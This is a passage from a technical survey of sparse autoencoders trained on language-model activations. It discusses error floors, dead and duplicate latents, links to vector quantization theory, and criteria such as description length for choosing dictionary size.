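For m = 768 and k = 32, the calculated error is 79% with 2,048 atoms, 70% with 16,384 and 63% with 131,072, which gives an average exponent of about 0.056. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Since t² grows only with the logarithm of n, the exponent keeps shrinking as the error falls. On a log-log plot the curve bends as if it were approaching a floor, but the error would still reach zero in the limit of infinite n, where every chosen atom points along the input. Gao and colleagues also note that their TopK autoencoders would reconstruct perfectly at infinite width, even before training.

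A real autoencoder may also remove very little of the noise. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of a million atoms removes only about 1.2% of the noise variance. If noise makes up a fifth of the total variance, that is 0.24% of the total. An active atom usually reduces the error more by fitting a structured feature, so the noise stays in the error as long as such features remain. This would also explain why the GPT-4 floor depends so little on k, falling by only 11% when k quadruples from 32 to 128.

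However, no one has shown that GPT-4's activations contain that much noise. Variation that a sparse code can't represent efficiently may still carry information the model uses.

### Error that stays constant with width

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* examines the floor by splitting the error vector in two. Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark used linear regression to predict each autoencoder's error from the original activation vector. The predicted part is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. For Gemma Scope autoencoders at middle layers of both Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at fixed sparsity as n grew, while the linear error fell. At other layers the nonlinear error also seemed to fall somewhat, though there was little data.

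They then fitted a power law plus a constant to the total error of autoencoders with about 60 active latents. It leveled off above the nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would also remain at very large widths. To explain this, they describe the error as a sum of three parts:

- *Absent features* are sparse features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. This part shrinks as n grows.
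- *Dense error* comes from variation that no small set of atoms can represent, such as noise.
- *Introduced error* comes from the autoencoder itself, when it uses imperfect atoms or coefficients.

They attribute the linear error mostly to absent features and dense variation, and the nonlinear error mostly to mistakes the autoencoder introduces. They found some support for this in a synthetic test that used an autoencoder's reconstructions as new data and added known amounts of noise. Noise in the data correlated at 0.98 with their estimate of the dense error, and noise in the reconstruction correlated at 0.90 with their estimate of the introduced error. The method did not work on sums of random vectors, so it depends on the data having the right structure.

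Other tests also suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and their latents were slightly harder to interpret. The nonlinear error therefore seems to contain fewer unlearned features.

If the autoencoder introduces the nonlinear error, a better encoder might reduce it. The greedy search described earlier used the same atoms and lowered total error by 3 to 5%, but it left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a simple encoder can't recover every sparse code, but the search result suggests that the encoder explains little of the constant error when the atoms are fixed. Poor atoms could still be a cause, because changing the encoder doesn't change them.

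Noise could also produce constant nonlinear error, even with perfect encoding. Suppose the best sparse code leaves a share D of white noise as error. On average over all directions, the best linear prediction of the error is D times the input. This prediction accounts for D² of the noise variance and leaves D(1 − D) as nonlinear error. At k = 50 in 2,304 dimensions, the bound on D falls from 67% with 16,384 atoms to 55% with 1,048,576. If a dictionary achieved the bound, its linear error would fall from 44% to 31% of the noise variance, while its nonlinear error would stay between 22% and 25%. This resembles the pattern in Gemma, even though the autoencoder makes no encoding mistakes. The paper does not consider this alternative, which requires the autoencoder to use a good share of its active atoms to encode noise.

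Undertraining may also contribute, since the token budgets of these Gemma Scope autoencoders grew too slowly with width. It is unlikely to fully explain floors in general, because Gao and colleagues trained to convergence and still needed a floor. But convergence only means that a run has stopped improving. On the synthetic manifolds of an earlier section, training settled on diluted codes even though a nearly perfect dictionary of the same size existed.

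## Wasted capacity: dead, duplicate and misplaced atoms

The measured scaling laws describe dictionaries as trained, including some atoms that contribute little or nothing. Quantization theory distinguishes three ways to waste a codebook's capacity: codewords with no data assigned to them, codewords in the wrong places, and cells with inefficient shapes.

### Codewords that no data reach

Lloyd's argument against empty cells, that an unused codeword could instead split an occupied cell, works in any dimension. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou et al., 2026) proves that for ordinary continuous data, every quantizer with the lowest possible error uses all n of its codewords, unless n codewords could bring the error to zero. An unused codeword at fixed n therefore shows that the optimization failed, though a codebook can also use every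 codeword and still place them badly.

Failure is common. In k-means, a codeword that starts far from the data may have no points assigned to it, so it has no mean to move to. The problem is worse in vector-quantized autoencoders. These networks encode an image as a set of vectors, replace each vector with its nearest codeword, and decode the result. They learn the codebook with an online form of k-means, in which each vector x moves only the nearest codeword c, by a small step η:

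$$c \leftarrow c + \eta\,(x - c) .$$

*Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) explains how codewords fall out of use, a problem called codebook collapse. Because the encoder learns at the same time as the codebook, each training step shifts all the vectors but moves only a few codewords. All the vectors in a codeword's cell can drift out before its next update, and if none return, the codeword never moves again. In tests on face images with 64-dimensional codewords, one existing method used 66% of the codewords in a codebook of 64, 3% in one of 1,024, and less than 1% in one of 8,912. Larger batches, which update more codewords per step, improved the images, as the explanation predicts.

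The usual fix is to reset idle codewords. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) describes a standard version in which, every 100 steps, each codeword that averages less than one assignment per step moves to a random encoder output. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) resets them to an average of recent outputs, which improved reconstruction. *DiVeQ* (2025) moves them onto codewords already in use, favoring the most used, which amounts to splitting occupied cells as in Lloyd's argument. Other methods pull every codeword toward each vector, with a weaker pull on distant ones, or train a single transformation that moves the whole codebook.

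Fang and colleagues compared training methods on the outputs of one frozen image encoder, always with 65,536 available codewords. The table shows five of their 13 results.

| Method | Codewords in use | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla VQ | 0.2% | 0.422 |
| Online VQ | 13.5% | 0.280 |
| EMA VQ | 65.5% | 0.217 |
| MMD VQ | 99.9% | 0.201 |
| FSQ, which rounds each coordinate separately | 100% | 0.272 |

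EMA VQ leaves a third of its codewords unused but has an error only 8% above the best, while FSQ uses all of its codewords and has an error 35% above the best. Across the 13 methods, the rank correlation with a standard measure of image error was 0.996 for distortion but only −0.54 for codebook use.

### Codewords in the wrong places

Bennett's integral gives the error for any placement of many codewords, not just the best one. Na and Neuhoff (1995), in *Bennett's integral for vector quantizers*, extended it to vector quantizers whose cells vary in shape:

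$$D \approx n^{-2/d} \int M(x)\, p(x)\, g(x)^{-2/d}\, dx .$$

As before, p is the density of the data and g is the density of the codewords. The new factor M describes the shape of the cells near x. For a cell S with codeword c,

$$M = \frac{\int_S \|y-c\|^2\,dy}{\mathrm{vol}(S)^{1+2/d}} ,$$

which does not depend on the size of the cell. It equals d/12 for cubes.

Suppose two regions have equal volume, with 90% of the data spread evenly over one and 10% over the other. If all cells have the same shape, the error depends only on how the codewords are divided between the regions. The table gives the error relative to the best division, which puts 68% of the codewords in the denser region in one dimension and 86% in ten.

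| Codewords in the busy region | Relative error, d = 1 | Relative error, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best share | 1 | 1 |
| 90%, the same share as the data | 3.80 | 1.002 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 1.07 |

In one dimension, allocating codewords in proportion to the data raises the error as much as losing half the codewords. In ten dimensions it barely raises the error, because a tenfold change in codeword density changes the width of a cell by only 26%. For Gaussian data in ten dimensions, giving the codewords the same density as the data produces an error about 2% above the minimum. In one dimension, the integral in the error formula is infinite, so the error falls more slowly than $n^{-2}$.

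### The shape of the cells

Among all shapes of a given volume, a ball has the smallest M. Balls can't fill space without gaps, so real cells do somewhat worse, but the ball limits what a better shape could gain. For a cube, M/d is always 1/12, or 0.0833. For a ball, it falls toward $1/(2\pi e)$, or 0.0586, as the dimension grows. The ratio of these numbers is

$$\frac{\pi e}{6} \approx 1.42 ,$$

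or 1.53 decibels. Replacing cubes with the best possible cells therefore never reduces the error by more than this factor. In ten dimensions, the limit is 1.21.

Long, thin cells can produce much more error than cubes. A rectangle ten times as long as it is wide has five times the error of a square with the same area. Gray and Neuhoff separate the effects of codeword placement and cell shape to explain why rounding Gaussian numbers one at a time gives 2.72 times Shannon's minimum error. When this rounding is treated as a quantizer of long vectors, misplaced codewords multiply the error by 1.54, oblong cells multiply it by 1.24, and the remaining factor of 1.42 arises because even cubes have more error than balls of the same volume. Na and Neuhoff show that quantizers built this way must compromise between good codeword placement and good cell shapes.

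### Whether an optimal dictionary can have dead atoms

The rule against unused codewords extends to sparse dictionaries if every vector receives its best possible code. The argument for this is short and does not come from these papers. If an atom is unused and the error is above zero, the dictionary reconstructs some data vector x imperfectly. Pointing the unused atom from the offset toward x lets that atom alone reconstruct x exactly, and it also reduces the error for vectors very close to x. No other vector gets worse, because each can keep its old code, so the original dictionary was not optimal.

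A TopK autoencoder lacks this guarantee because its encoder can't treat x separately from other vectors. The redirected latent may fire on other vectors and displace atoms needed to reconstruct them, and at x it fires alongside k − 1 others. The condition that the error is above zero also matters more than it does for quantizers. With k = 2, for example, four atoms reconstruct a circle exactly, so a fifth can't reduce the error. But autoencoders trained on language model activations leave a substantial error, so this exception can't explain their dead latents.

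### How many latents die

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2% of latents were dead in the autoencoder with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million, which left 12 million alive. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in their autoencoder with 16 million latents.

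Both groups counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in 10 million tokens. A latent that fires once per 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of not firing in that many tokens, so some "dead" latents may represent very rare features. *SynthSAEBench* found that on synthetic data, with 15 active latents per input, many latents were counted as dead despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive them, but they still fired occasionally.

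By 2026, the share of latents that died depended mainly on the model under study. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) used one configuration on language, vision, protein and genomic models, and found death rates from under 5% to over 95%. They could train autoencoders with no dead latents on every language model they tested, but on many protein and vision models even the best settings left most latents dead.

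Sparsity also affects how many latents die. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained autoencoders with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Google's Gemini. Without an auxiliary loss, 29% of latents were dead at k = 64, 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256. With the loss, 0.4% were dead at k = 64 and 2% at k = 128. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) also reports that sparser autoencoders took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never revived them all. This is probably because the average latent fires on only k/n of the inputs, so it is updated less often when k is smaller.

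### Why latents die and how to revive them

A latent that never fires receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so its weights stay where they are. Resampling, an early remedy, works much like a codebook reset: it periodically points dead latents toward inputs with high error. Gao and colleagues instead combined two methods. At the start of training, they made each latent's encoder row parallel to its atom. They also added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which works as follows:

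1. Flag every latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. For each input, compute the error of the main reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Take the flagged latents with the highest values on that input, typically 512 of them, and use them to form a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error.
4. Add $\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$ to the training loss, typically with a weight of 1/32.

The dead latents thus learn to represent what the live ones miss, and this adds about 10% to the computation. In tests with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, most of the improvement came from combining the two methods.

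The causes of death are not quite those of codebook collapse. The language model is frozen while the autoencoder trains, so its activation vectors don't drift. Simon and colleagues found another cause in the mean of the activations, μ. Before training, the value of a latent with encoder row w is

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu) .$$

The first term is the same for every input. Let γ be the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If γ is large, the first term almost entirely determines which latents activate. About half the latents have a strongly negative first term and never rise above zero. TopK selects the same k latents for every input, the ones most aligned with the mean.

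For large γ, the expected share of latents that are dead at the start is about

$$\Phi\!\left(t - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right) ,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, t is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability k/n, and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. With k = 64, n = 8,192 and γ = 15, the formula gives 98%. On the protein model AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15, Simon and colleagues measured 98%. Across 454 layers of many models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the initial death rate.

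Training can fix this by moving the autoencoder's offset to the mean, but this is slow when the mean is large. In synthetic tests with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK doesn't help latents whose values are always negative, because the ReLU blocks AuxK's gradient too. It works better to start the offset at the center of the data, as Gao and colleagues had already done. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and 25% with AuxK, but almost none with a centered start.

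Centering still left about 58% of latents dead on the genomic model Evo1. Four of the model's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so latents that point in other directions are rarely selected. Rescaling all components to equal variance left no dead latents.

### What dead atoms cost

The width exponent gives a rough price for dead atoms. If the error above the floor falls as $n^{-0.18}$, roughly the rate fitted to GPT-4 at k = 50, and the living atoms do as well as a properly trained smaller dictionary, then having 12 of 34 million latents alive multiplies that error by

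$$\left(\frac{34}{12}\right)^{0.18} \approx 1.21 .$$

This is an illustrative calculation, since the exponent comes from a different model. The next table applies it to other death rates.

| Share of latents dead | Increase in error above the floor |
|---|---|
| 7% | 1.3% |
| 35% | 8% |
| 65% | 21% |
| 90% | 51% |

The effect on total error is smaller still. With GPT-4's fitted floor at k = 50, total error would rise from 26.4% to 27.9% of the variance if only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. But the encoder calculates a value for every latent on every token, so about 65% of that computation would be spent on dead latents.

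Dead atoms add little error only because error falls so slowly with n. When atoms tile a circle, error falls as 1/n², so the same fraction of dead atoms would multiply the error by 8.

The calculation also assumes that whatever made some atoms die did not harm the rest. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them well. A centered autoencoder with 2,048 latents captured 100, while an uncentered one with 8,192 captured only 73. If about 75% of the uncentered latents were dead, as on the layer described above, both autoencoders had about 2,000 live latents, so those in the uncentered one were probably worse too.

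### Duplicate and misplaced atoms

Two identical codewords waste one codeword, but two identical latents in a TopK autoencoder also waste one of the k active places, because they fire together. With 1,048,576 latents and k = 64, GPT-4's fitted law gives an error of 31.3%. If half the latents died, the error would be 33.1%. If every latent had an exact copy, the autoencoder would behave like one with half as many latents and k = 32, and the error would be 37.5%. Having a copy of every latent is an extreme case, but the redundant atoms in a diluted code also waste active places.

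Atoms that point in poor directions can increase the error much more than losing atoms does. In Korznikov and colleagues' Gemma experiment, frozen random atoms left 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for trained ones. Even with the steeper exponent of about 0.39 fitted to Gemma, a dictionary would have to lose more than 90% of its atoms for the error to rise that much.

Dividing a dictionary's atoms poorly among features may raise the error very little. The earlier table for two regions also applies to two manifolds of equal size that are tiled by atoms, where one is active nine times as often as the other. If both are ten-dimensional, dividing the atoms equally gives the rarer manifold 3.6 times as many as the best division does, but raises the error by only 7%.

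The closest counterpart to cell shape is how evenly the atoms are spread, which made little difference in the white-noise simulations by Fletcher and colleagues.

### When unused entries are optimal

The rule against unused codewords assumes that all labels have the same length. Yang and colleagues explain that with variable-length labels, the ideal length for a codeword with probability P is about $-\log_2 P$ bits. If the objective penalizes each bit, an extra codeword is worth using only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the average length penalty.

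For data spread evenly over an interval, one codeword leaves 100% of the variance as error, two leave 25%, four leave 6.25%, and eight leave 1.6%. Each doubling adds one bit, and successive bits reduce the error by 75, 18.75 and 4.7 percentage points. If each bit carries a penalty equal to 10% of the variance, the best quantizer uses four codewords. Given a codebook of 1,024, it would leave 1,020 unused.

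Penalizing the number of bits used also changes where codewords should go. According to Gray and Neuhoff, the best codeword density at high rates is then uniform, however unevenly the data are distributed, because short labels for common cells remove the need to concentrate codewords in dense regions.

Ordinary autoencoder training does not penalize a rare latent for needing a longer code than a common one. Dead latents in these autoencoders are therefore not savings in code length, although counting bits can be a good reason to choose a smaller n in the first place.

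### What squared error can reveal

All three kinds of waste contribute to total error, but a single measurement of that error can't separate them. Dead latents are easy to count, and deleting them leaves the error unchanged. Comparing encoder rows and atoms reveals exact duplicates. Misplaced atoms are harder to identify, because doing so requires finding a better dictionary of the same size.

If the same share of latents dies at every width, the error curve moves up but keeps its slope, so the extra error is included in the fitted constant. Inefficient cell shapes have the same effect if their inefficiency is the same at every width. If the share of dead latents grows with width, the curve becomes flatter. Between the smallest and largest autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained, n grew 32-fold, but the number of living latents grew only about 11-fold. If the true exponent were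 0.18 for living latents, a fit against n would then give 0.13. The series that Gao and colleagues fitted should be largely free of this bias because AuxK left few latents dead.

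## Choosing the dictionary size

At fixed k, the lowest possible error never rises as n grows, so error alone can't identify the right dictionary size. Minimizing it favors ever wider dictionaries, and Gao and colleagues warned that an infinitely wide one would be uninteresting. They add that comparing errors across different n isn't quite fair, because a code with more latents to choose from can carry more information.

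A series of real autoencoders is a good test for any rule for choosing the dictionary size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight on one layer of GPT-2 small, each with 300 million tokens and the same sparsity penalty. The last column of the table, which is not in their paper, counts $\log_2 n$ bits to identify each active latent and 7 bits for its coefficient.

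| Latents n | Active latents per token | Squared error | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 695 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 858 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 926 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 |

### A price per bit

The earlier example with a penalty on each bit is a case of entropy-constrained quantization, which minimizes

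$$D + \lambda H ,$$

where λ is the price of a bit and H is the entropy of the codeword choice. György and Linder (2002), in *On the Structure of Optimal Entropy-Constrained Scalar Quantizers*, credit an effective algorithm for this to Philip Chou and colleagues, who published it in 1989. It resembles k-means, but it assigns each vector x to the codeword $c_i$ with the smallest value of

$$\|x-c_i\|^2 + \lambda \log_2\frac{1}{p_i} ,$$

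where $p_i$ is the share of vectors that currently use $c_i$. A rare codeword therefore loses vectors to more common neighbors and may end up with none.

At high rates in d dimensions, the error is proportional to $2^{-2R/d}$, so one more bit lowers it by about $(2\ln 2/d)\,D$. Setting this saving equal to λ gives

$$D = \frac{\lambda d}{2\ln 2} .$$

The optimal error therefore depends only on the penalty and the dimension. Because the optimal codeword density is uniform in this setting, that error also determines the cell size. The dictionary size n is then the volume of the data divided by the volume of one cell.

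This argument leaves n undefined for data that extend to infinity. György, Linder and colleagues (2003), in *Do Optimal Entropy-Constrained Quantizers Have a Finite or Infinite Number of Codewords?*, show that an optimal codebook for such data is infinite if the distribution has heavy tails. Betts and Chou, in *When Optimal Entropy-Constrained Quantizers Have Only A Finite Number of Codewords*, prove that it is finite if the tails are light enough. For squared error, a rough argument places the boundary at Gaussian tails. Giving points at distance r from the center their own codeword reduces the error by about r², but their label adds a penalty of λ times the logarithm of one over their probability. For a Gaussian distribution, that logarithm also grows as r². If the tails are lighter, the penalty eventually exceeds the reduction in error, while heavier tails keep new codewords worthwhile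 at any distance.

Setting a penalty per bit, λ, also selects a size for the GPT-2 autoencoders, but the selected size is sensitive to λ. The sum of error and bit penalty is lowest with 1,536 latents when λ is 0.0039 units of error per bit, and with 49,152 latents when λ is 0.0037. This 5% change in λ changes the selected size 32-fold because error falls almost linearly with the number of bits over most of this range. The data don't determine λ, so this rule mostly replaces the choice of n with a choice of λ.

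### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, avoid setting a price by fixing the error instead. They treat an autoencoder as a way to send activation vectors to someone who has the decoder, and look for the shortest message that keeps the error within a chosen tolerance. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the largest acceptable error.
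2. Train autoencoders with different n and k that meet it.
3. Round the coefficients as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. For each latent, compute the entropy of its rounded values, including zero, and add up the entropies.
5. Select the autoencoder with the smallest sum.

A simpler upper bound on the message length is $k(B+\log_2 n)$, with B bits per coefficient. The table above uses this formula with B = 7. For an autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, it gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activation values directly would take 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary would have one atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The paper reports 13,993 bits for this case, but it multiplies the label length by 7 where the formula adds 7. The correct result is 2,006 bits. The autoencoder's message is still shorter, but by a much smaller margin. The autoencoder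 is also lossy, explaining 93% of the variance, whereas the two extremes are exact.

A lookup table for an actual data set would need far fewer bits. With one atom for each of 300 million activation vectors, a label takes 28 bits and a coefficient 7, or 35 in total. By this count, memorizing the data easily beats any sparse autoencoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the bits needed to describe the decoder because these don't grow with the amount of data. That is true of a fixed dictionary, but a lookup table grows with every vector it stores. Measuring error on new data, as they did in their experiment, also rules out simple memorization.

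Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK autoencoders on images of handwritten digits to the same test error, with about 5 bits per active coefficient. In narrow autoencoders with many active latents, the atoms were small fragments of digits, and the coefficients took up most of the message. In wide autoencoders with few active latents, the atoms looked like whole digits from the data set, and specifying which atoms were active took many bits. An intermediate width gave the shortest message, and its atoms resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. The message began to lengthen at about the width where dead latents became more common, though the researchers did not test this link systematically.

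This is encouraging, but digits are a favorable case because people already know that strokes are sensible parts. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) takes a related approach, adding a penalty that concentrates use on fewer atoms. Its dictionary reconstructed small color images better than an L1-penalized one while using fewer atoms. Neither experiment shows that choosing the dictionary with the shortest description gives a sensible size for a language model.

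### Counting the dictionary's own bits

The fitted law for GPT-4 allows a rough test of the criterion at that scale. The next table lists the n that gives an error of 30% at each k. This calculation is not in any of these papers. The third column uses the same formula as before. The fourth divides the dictionary's storage size by 40 billion tokens, assuming 10,000-dimensional atoms with 16 bits per number.

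| Active atoms k | Atoms n for 30% error | Code, bits per token | Dictionary, bits per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 392 million | 569 | 1,568 | 2,137 |
| 26 | 36 million | 834 | 143 | 977 |
| 32 | 16 million | 989 | 63 | 1,052 |
| 64 | 1.9 million | 1,781 | 7 | 1,788 |
| 128 | 415,000 | 3,285 | 2 | 3,286 |

If message length includes only the code, using fewer active atoms and more total atoms always shortens the message over this range. Extrapolating the law further puts the minimum at k = 2 with about $10^{25}$ atoms. This extrapolation has no practical meaning, but it leads back to the degenerate solution that the criterion was meant to exclude.

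Enlarging the dictionary reduces error much more than using the same number of bits for extra active atoms. With 1 million atoms and k = 50, doubling the dictionary adds 50 bits per token and lowers the error by 1.6 percentage points. Using those 50 bits for about two more active atoms would lower it by only 0.2 points.

When the description includes the dictionary, it is shortest at about 36 million atoms. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011), by Ramirez and Sapiro, uses this stricter version of the minimum description length principle, in which the description must include the model's own parameters. The selected size then depends on how many tokens the dictionary encodes. With 400 billion tokens instead of 40 billion, the minimum moves to about 200 million atoms and k = 18. These numbers are only illustrative, because the law was fitted to converged autoencoders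 with fewer than 16 million atoms. They still show that the shortest description gives a size specific to the data set and error tolerance, rather than the number of features in the network.

### A jump in the error curve

Sugar and James (2003), in *Finding the number of clusters in a dataset*, choose the number of codewords n from the shape of the error curve instead of using a penalty. If d-dimensional data have no clusters, the error D falls roughly as $n^{-2/d}$, so $D^{-d/2}$ grows in proportion to n. If the data consist of G tight, widely separated clusters, then with fewer than G codewords some clusters must share one, so D is large and $D^{-d/2}$ is close to zero. At n = G, the error drops suddenly to the spread within clusters, and $D^{-d/2}$ jumps. In ten dimensions, halving the error multiplies $D^{-d/2}$ by 32. The method selects the n at which $D^{-d/2}$ increases most from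 its value at n − 1.

With k active atoms, the power has to change. The lower bound for white noise falls as $n^{-2k/(m-k)}$, which suggests plotting

$$D^{-(m-k)/(2k)} .$$

For unstructured data, this would roughly double whenever n doubles. If the data has a true number of features, there should be one much larger increase at that number, followed by a return to doubling.

For the GPT-2 autoencoders, m is 768 and k is about 43, so the power is 8.4. Over the seven doublings from 768 to 98,304 latents, the transformed error grows by factors of 5.5, 3.9, 3.5, 2.5, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.7. The first two factors are somewhat too high because the number of active latents also rose. The growth slows gradually, with no isolated jump. This doesn't rule out a true number in that range, since doubling the size at each step could blur a jump.

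A fair test would need closely spaced dictionary sizes with the same k, all equally well trained, because the transformation magnifies small training differences. For Gemma-2-2B with k = 50, it raises the error to the power 22.5, so a 1% difference in error changes the result by about 25%. The test would also need the right comparison curve, because activation vectors without discrete features might still contain manifolds or have unequal variances.

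Even then, the curve might not have a jump. Clustered data produce one because there are no more separate groups to find once n reaches the number of clusters. If feature frequencies follow a power law, each new feature is only slightly rarer than the last, so the curve stays smooth.

### What the amount of data allows

More parameters usually need more data. For a codebook of fixed size, Peter Bartlett, Tamás Linder and Gábor Lugosi proved in 1998 that no training method can guarantee an excess error that falls faster than $N^{-1/2}$, where N is the number of training vectors. For dictionaries, Daniel Vainsencher, Shie Mannor and Alfred Bruckstein proved in 2011 that the gap between training error and error on new data is at most of the order of

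$$\sqrt{\frac{m\,n\,\ln(Nk)}{N}}$$

for vectors of length at most 1, if the atoms don't overlap too much. To keep this bound constant, N has to grow slightly faster than n.

The bound is too loose to be useful for choosing a dictionary size. For the widest GPT-2 autoencoder, it is about 2.4 if its unspecified constant is 1, although the squared error of such vectors need never exceed 1. A simple estimate is much lower: if the codes are already known, fitting n atoms to N vectors by least squares raises the error on new data by a fraction of roughly n/N, which is 0.03% here. The true excess is probably larger because training must also find the codes, but the two figures leave a very wide range for it.

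Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grows more slowly, at about $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4 and $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a run can stop improving before every atom is accurate. At fixed $k$, the average atom is active on $kN/n$ of the $N$ training tokens. If $N$ grows as $n^{0.6}$, the average atom in a dictionary 1,000 times as large gets about 6% as many examples. Gao and colleagues point out that the trend must break eventually, since the number of tokens that train each atom would otherwise approach zero.

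*How many clusters?* (2003), by Susanne Still and William Bialek, gives a method for choosing the largest number of clusters that can be told apart given the size of the data set. A comparable rule for dictionaries would limit the dictionary size n to the number of features that occur often enough to learn. That number grows with the training data, as in the limited-data part of Brill's theory.

### What larger dictionaries add

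The rules so far treat atoms as interchangeable, but someone using a dictionary to interpret a network cares which atoms it contains. Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders converge on "canonical units", which would be unique, complete and impossible to divide further.

A test called stitching adds latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. An added latent that lowers the error supplies information the smaller autoencoder lacked, while one that raises the error duplicates something already there. Cosine similarity predicts the outcome fairly well, and latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller autoencoder tend to lower the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of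 only about 0.3.

The other latents were mostly variants of existing ones. Some came from feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. Others resembled two or more latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined them. Doubling n therefore added missing features but also rearranged existing ones.

For the second test, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 autoencoder. It used about four latents to reconstruct each atom. An atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the correct atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

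The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the atoms. By the white-noise bound, four directions chosen from 2,304 could explain at most about 10% of the variance of random 768-dimensional vectors, so the atoms share structure. But the other 45% is unexplained, so many atoms are not simply sums of a few simpler ones. Near-duplicate atoms would also make the set easier to reconstruct, even if no atom combined several concepts.

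Leask and colleagues use an example of three colors and three shapes to show why sparsity favors combined features. Six atoms, one for each color and one for each shape, can describe any colored shape with two active at a time. With nine atoms, one for each combination, only one has to be active. The larger dictionary gives a sparser description but contains no new information.

Whether description length favors the larger dictionary depends on how the bits are counted. If all nine combinations are equally common, naming the object takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits with either dictionary. But the criterion of Ayonrinde and colleagues adds up the entropies of separate latents, which gives 5.5 bits for the six atoms and 4.5 for the nine combined atoms. It therefore favors the combined atoms unless storing three more atoms takes more bits than they save.

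For rarer features, however, two separate latents can take fewer bits than three, with the third representing the combination. Suppose two independent features each occur in 10% of inputs. Two latents take 0.938 bits, while three take 0.954. The third latent saves bits only when the correlation between the features exceeds about 0.16. These numbers follow from formulas derived by Ayonrinde and colleagues. A sparsity penalty, by contrast, is lower with the third latent whenever the two features ever occur together.

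Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of indivisible features, and they advise trying several widths for each task. Their evidence comes from two language models and excludes very large autoencoders. It shows that these autoencoders didn't learn such a set, but it can't show that none exists.

### The cost of one concept per atom

A dictionary with low error can still have atoms that mix unrelated concepts. Mencattini and colleagues measure this polysemanticity as

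$$P = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(w_i, v_\ell)\Big) ,$$

where the $v_\ell$ are the true concept directions. P is zero if every atom points along one concept. Their first theorem says that tightening the limit on P can never lower the minimum error at a given sparsity, or the minimum number of active latents at a given error. This follows directly from the definitions, because a stricter limit leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from.

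The size of the penalty depends on how often concepts occur together. Mencattini and colleagues analyze perpendicular concepts of equal strength that are either present or absent. If each atom represents one concept, every concept present either uses one active latent or adds one unit of error. The average error plus the average number of active latents therefore equals the average number of concepts present. A mixed atom can lower this sum because it can reconstruct two concepts with one active latent.

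Suppose a dictionary has two atoms, which can both be active, to represent three concepts, A, B and C. A and B occur together in 10% of inputs, and each occurs alone in 1%. With separate atoms for B and C, the dictionary fails to represent A in the 11% of inputs where it occurs, so the average error is 0.11. With one atom for A and B together and another for C, there is an error only when A or B occurs alone, so the average error is 0.02. The combined atom gives a lower error because A and B often occur together, and how often they do so need not match their correlation.

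In this model, increasing the dictionary size n can either discourage or encourage mixed atoms. With a third atom, separate atoms can reconstruct everything, so mixing no longer helps. But if k, the number of active atoms, is 1, separate atoms can't reconstruct A and B together at any n, and a larger dictionary makes room for a combined atom. Increasing n alone therefore doesn't guarantee purer atoms, because k must also be large enough for the concepts that occur together.

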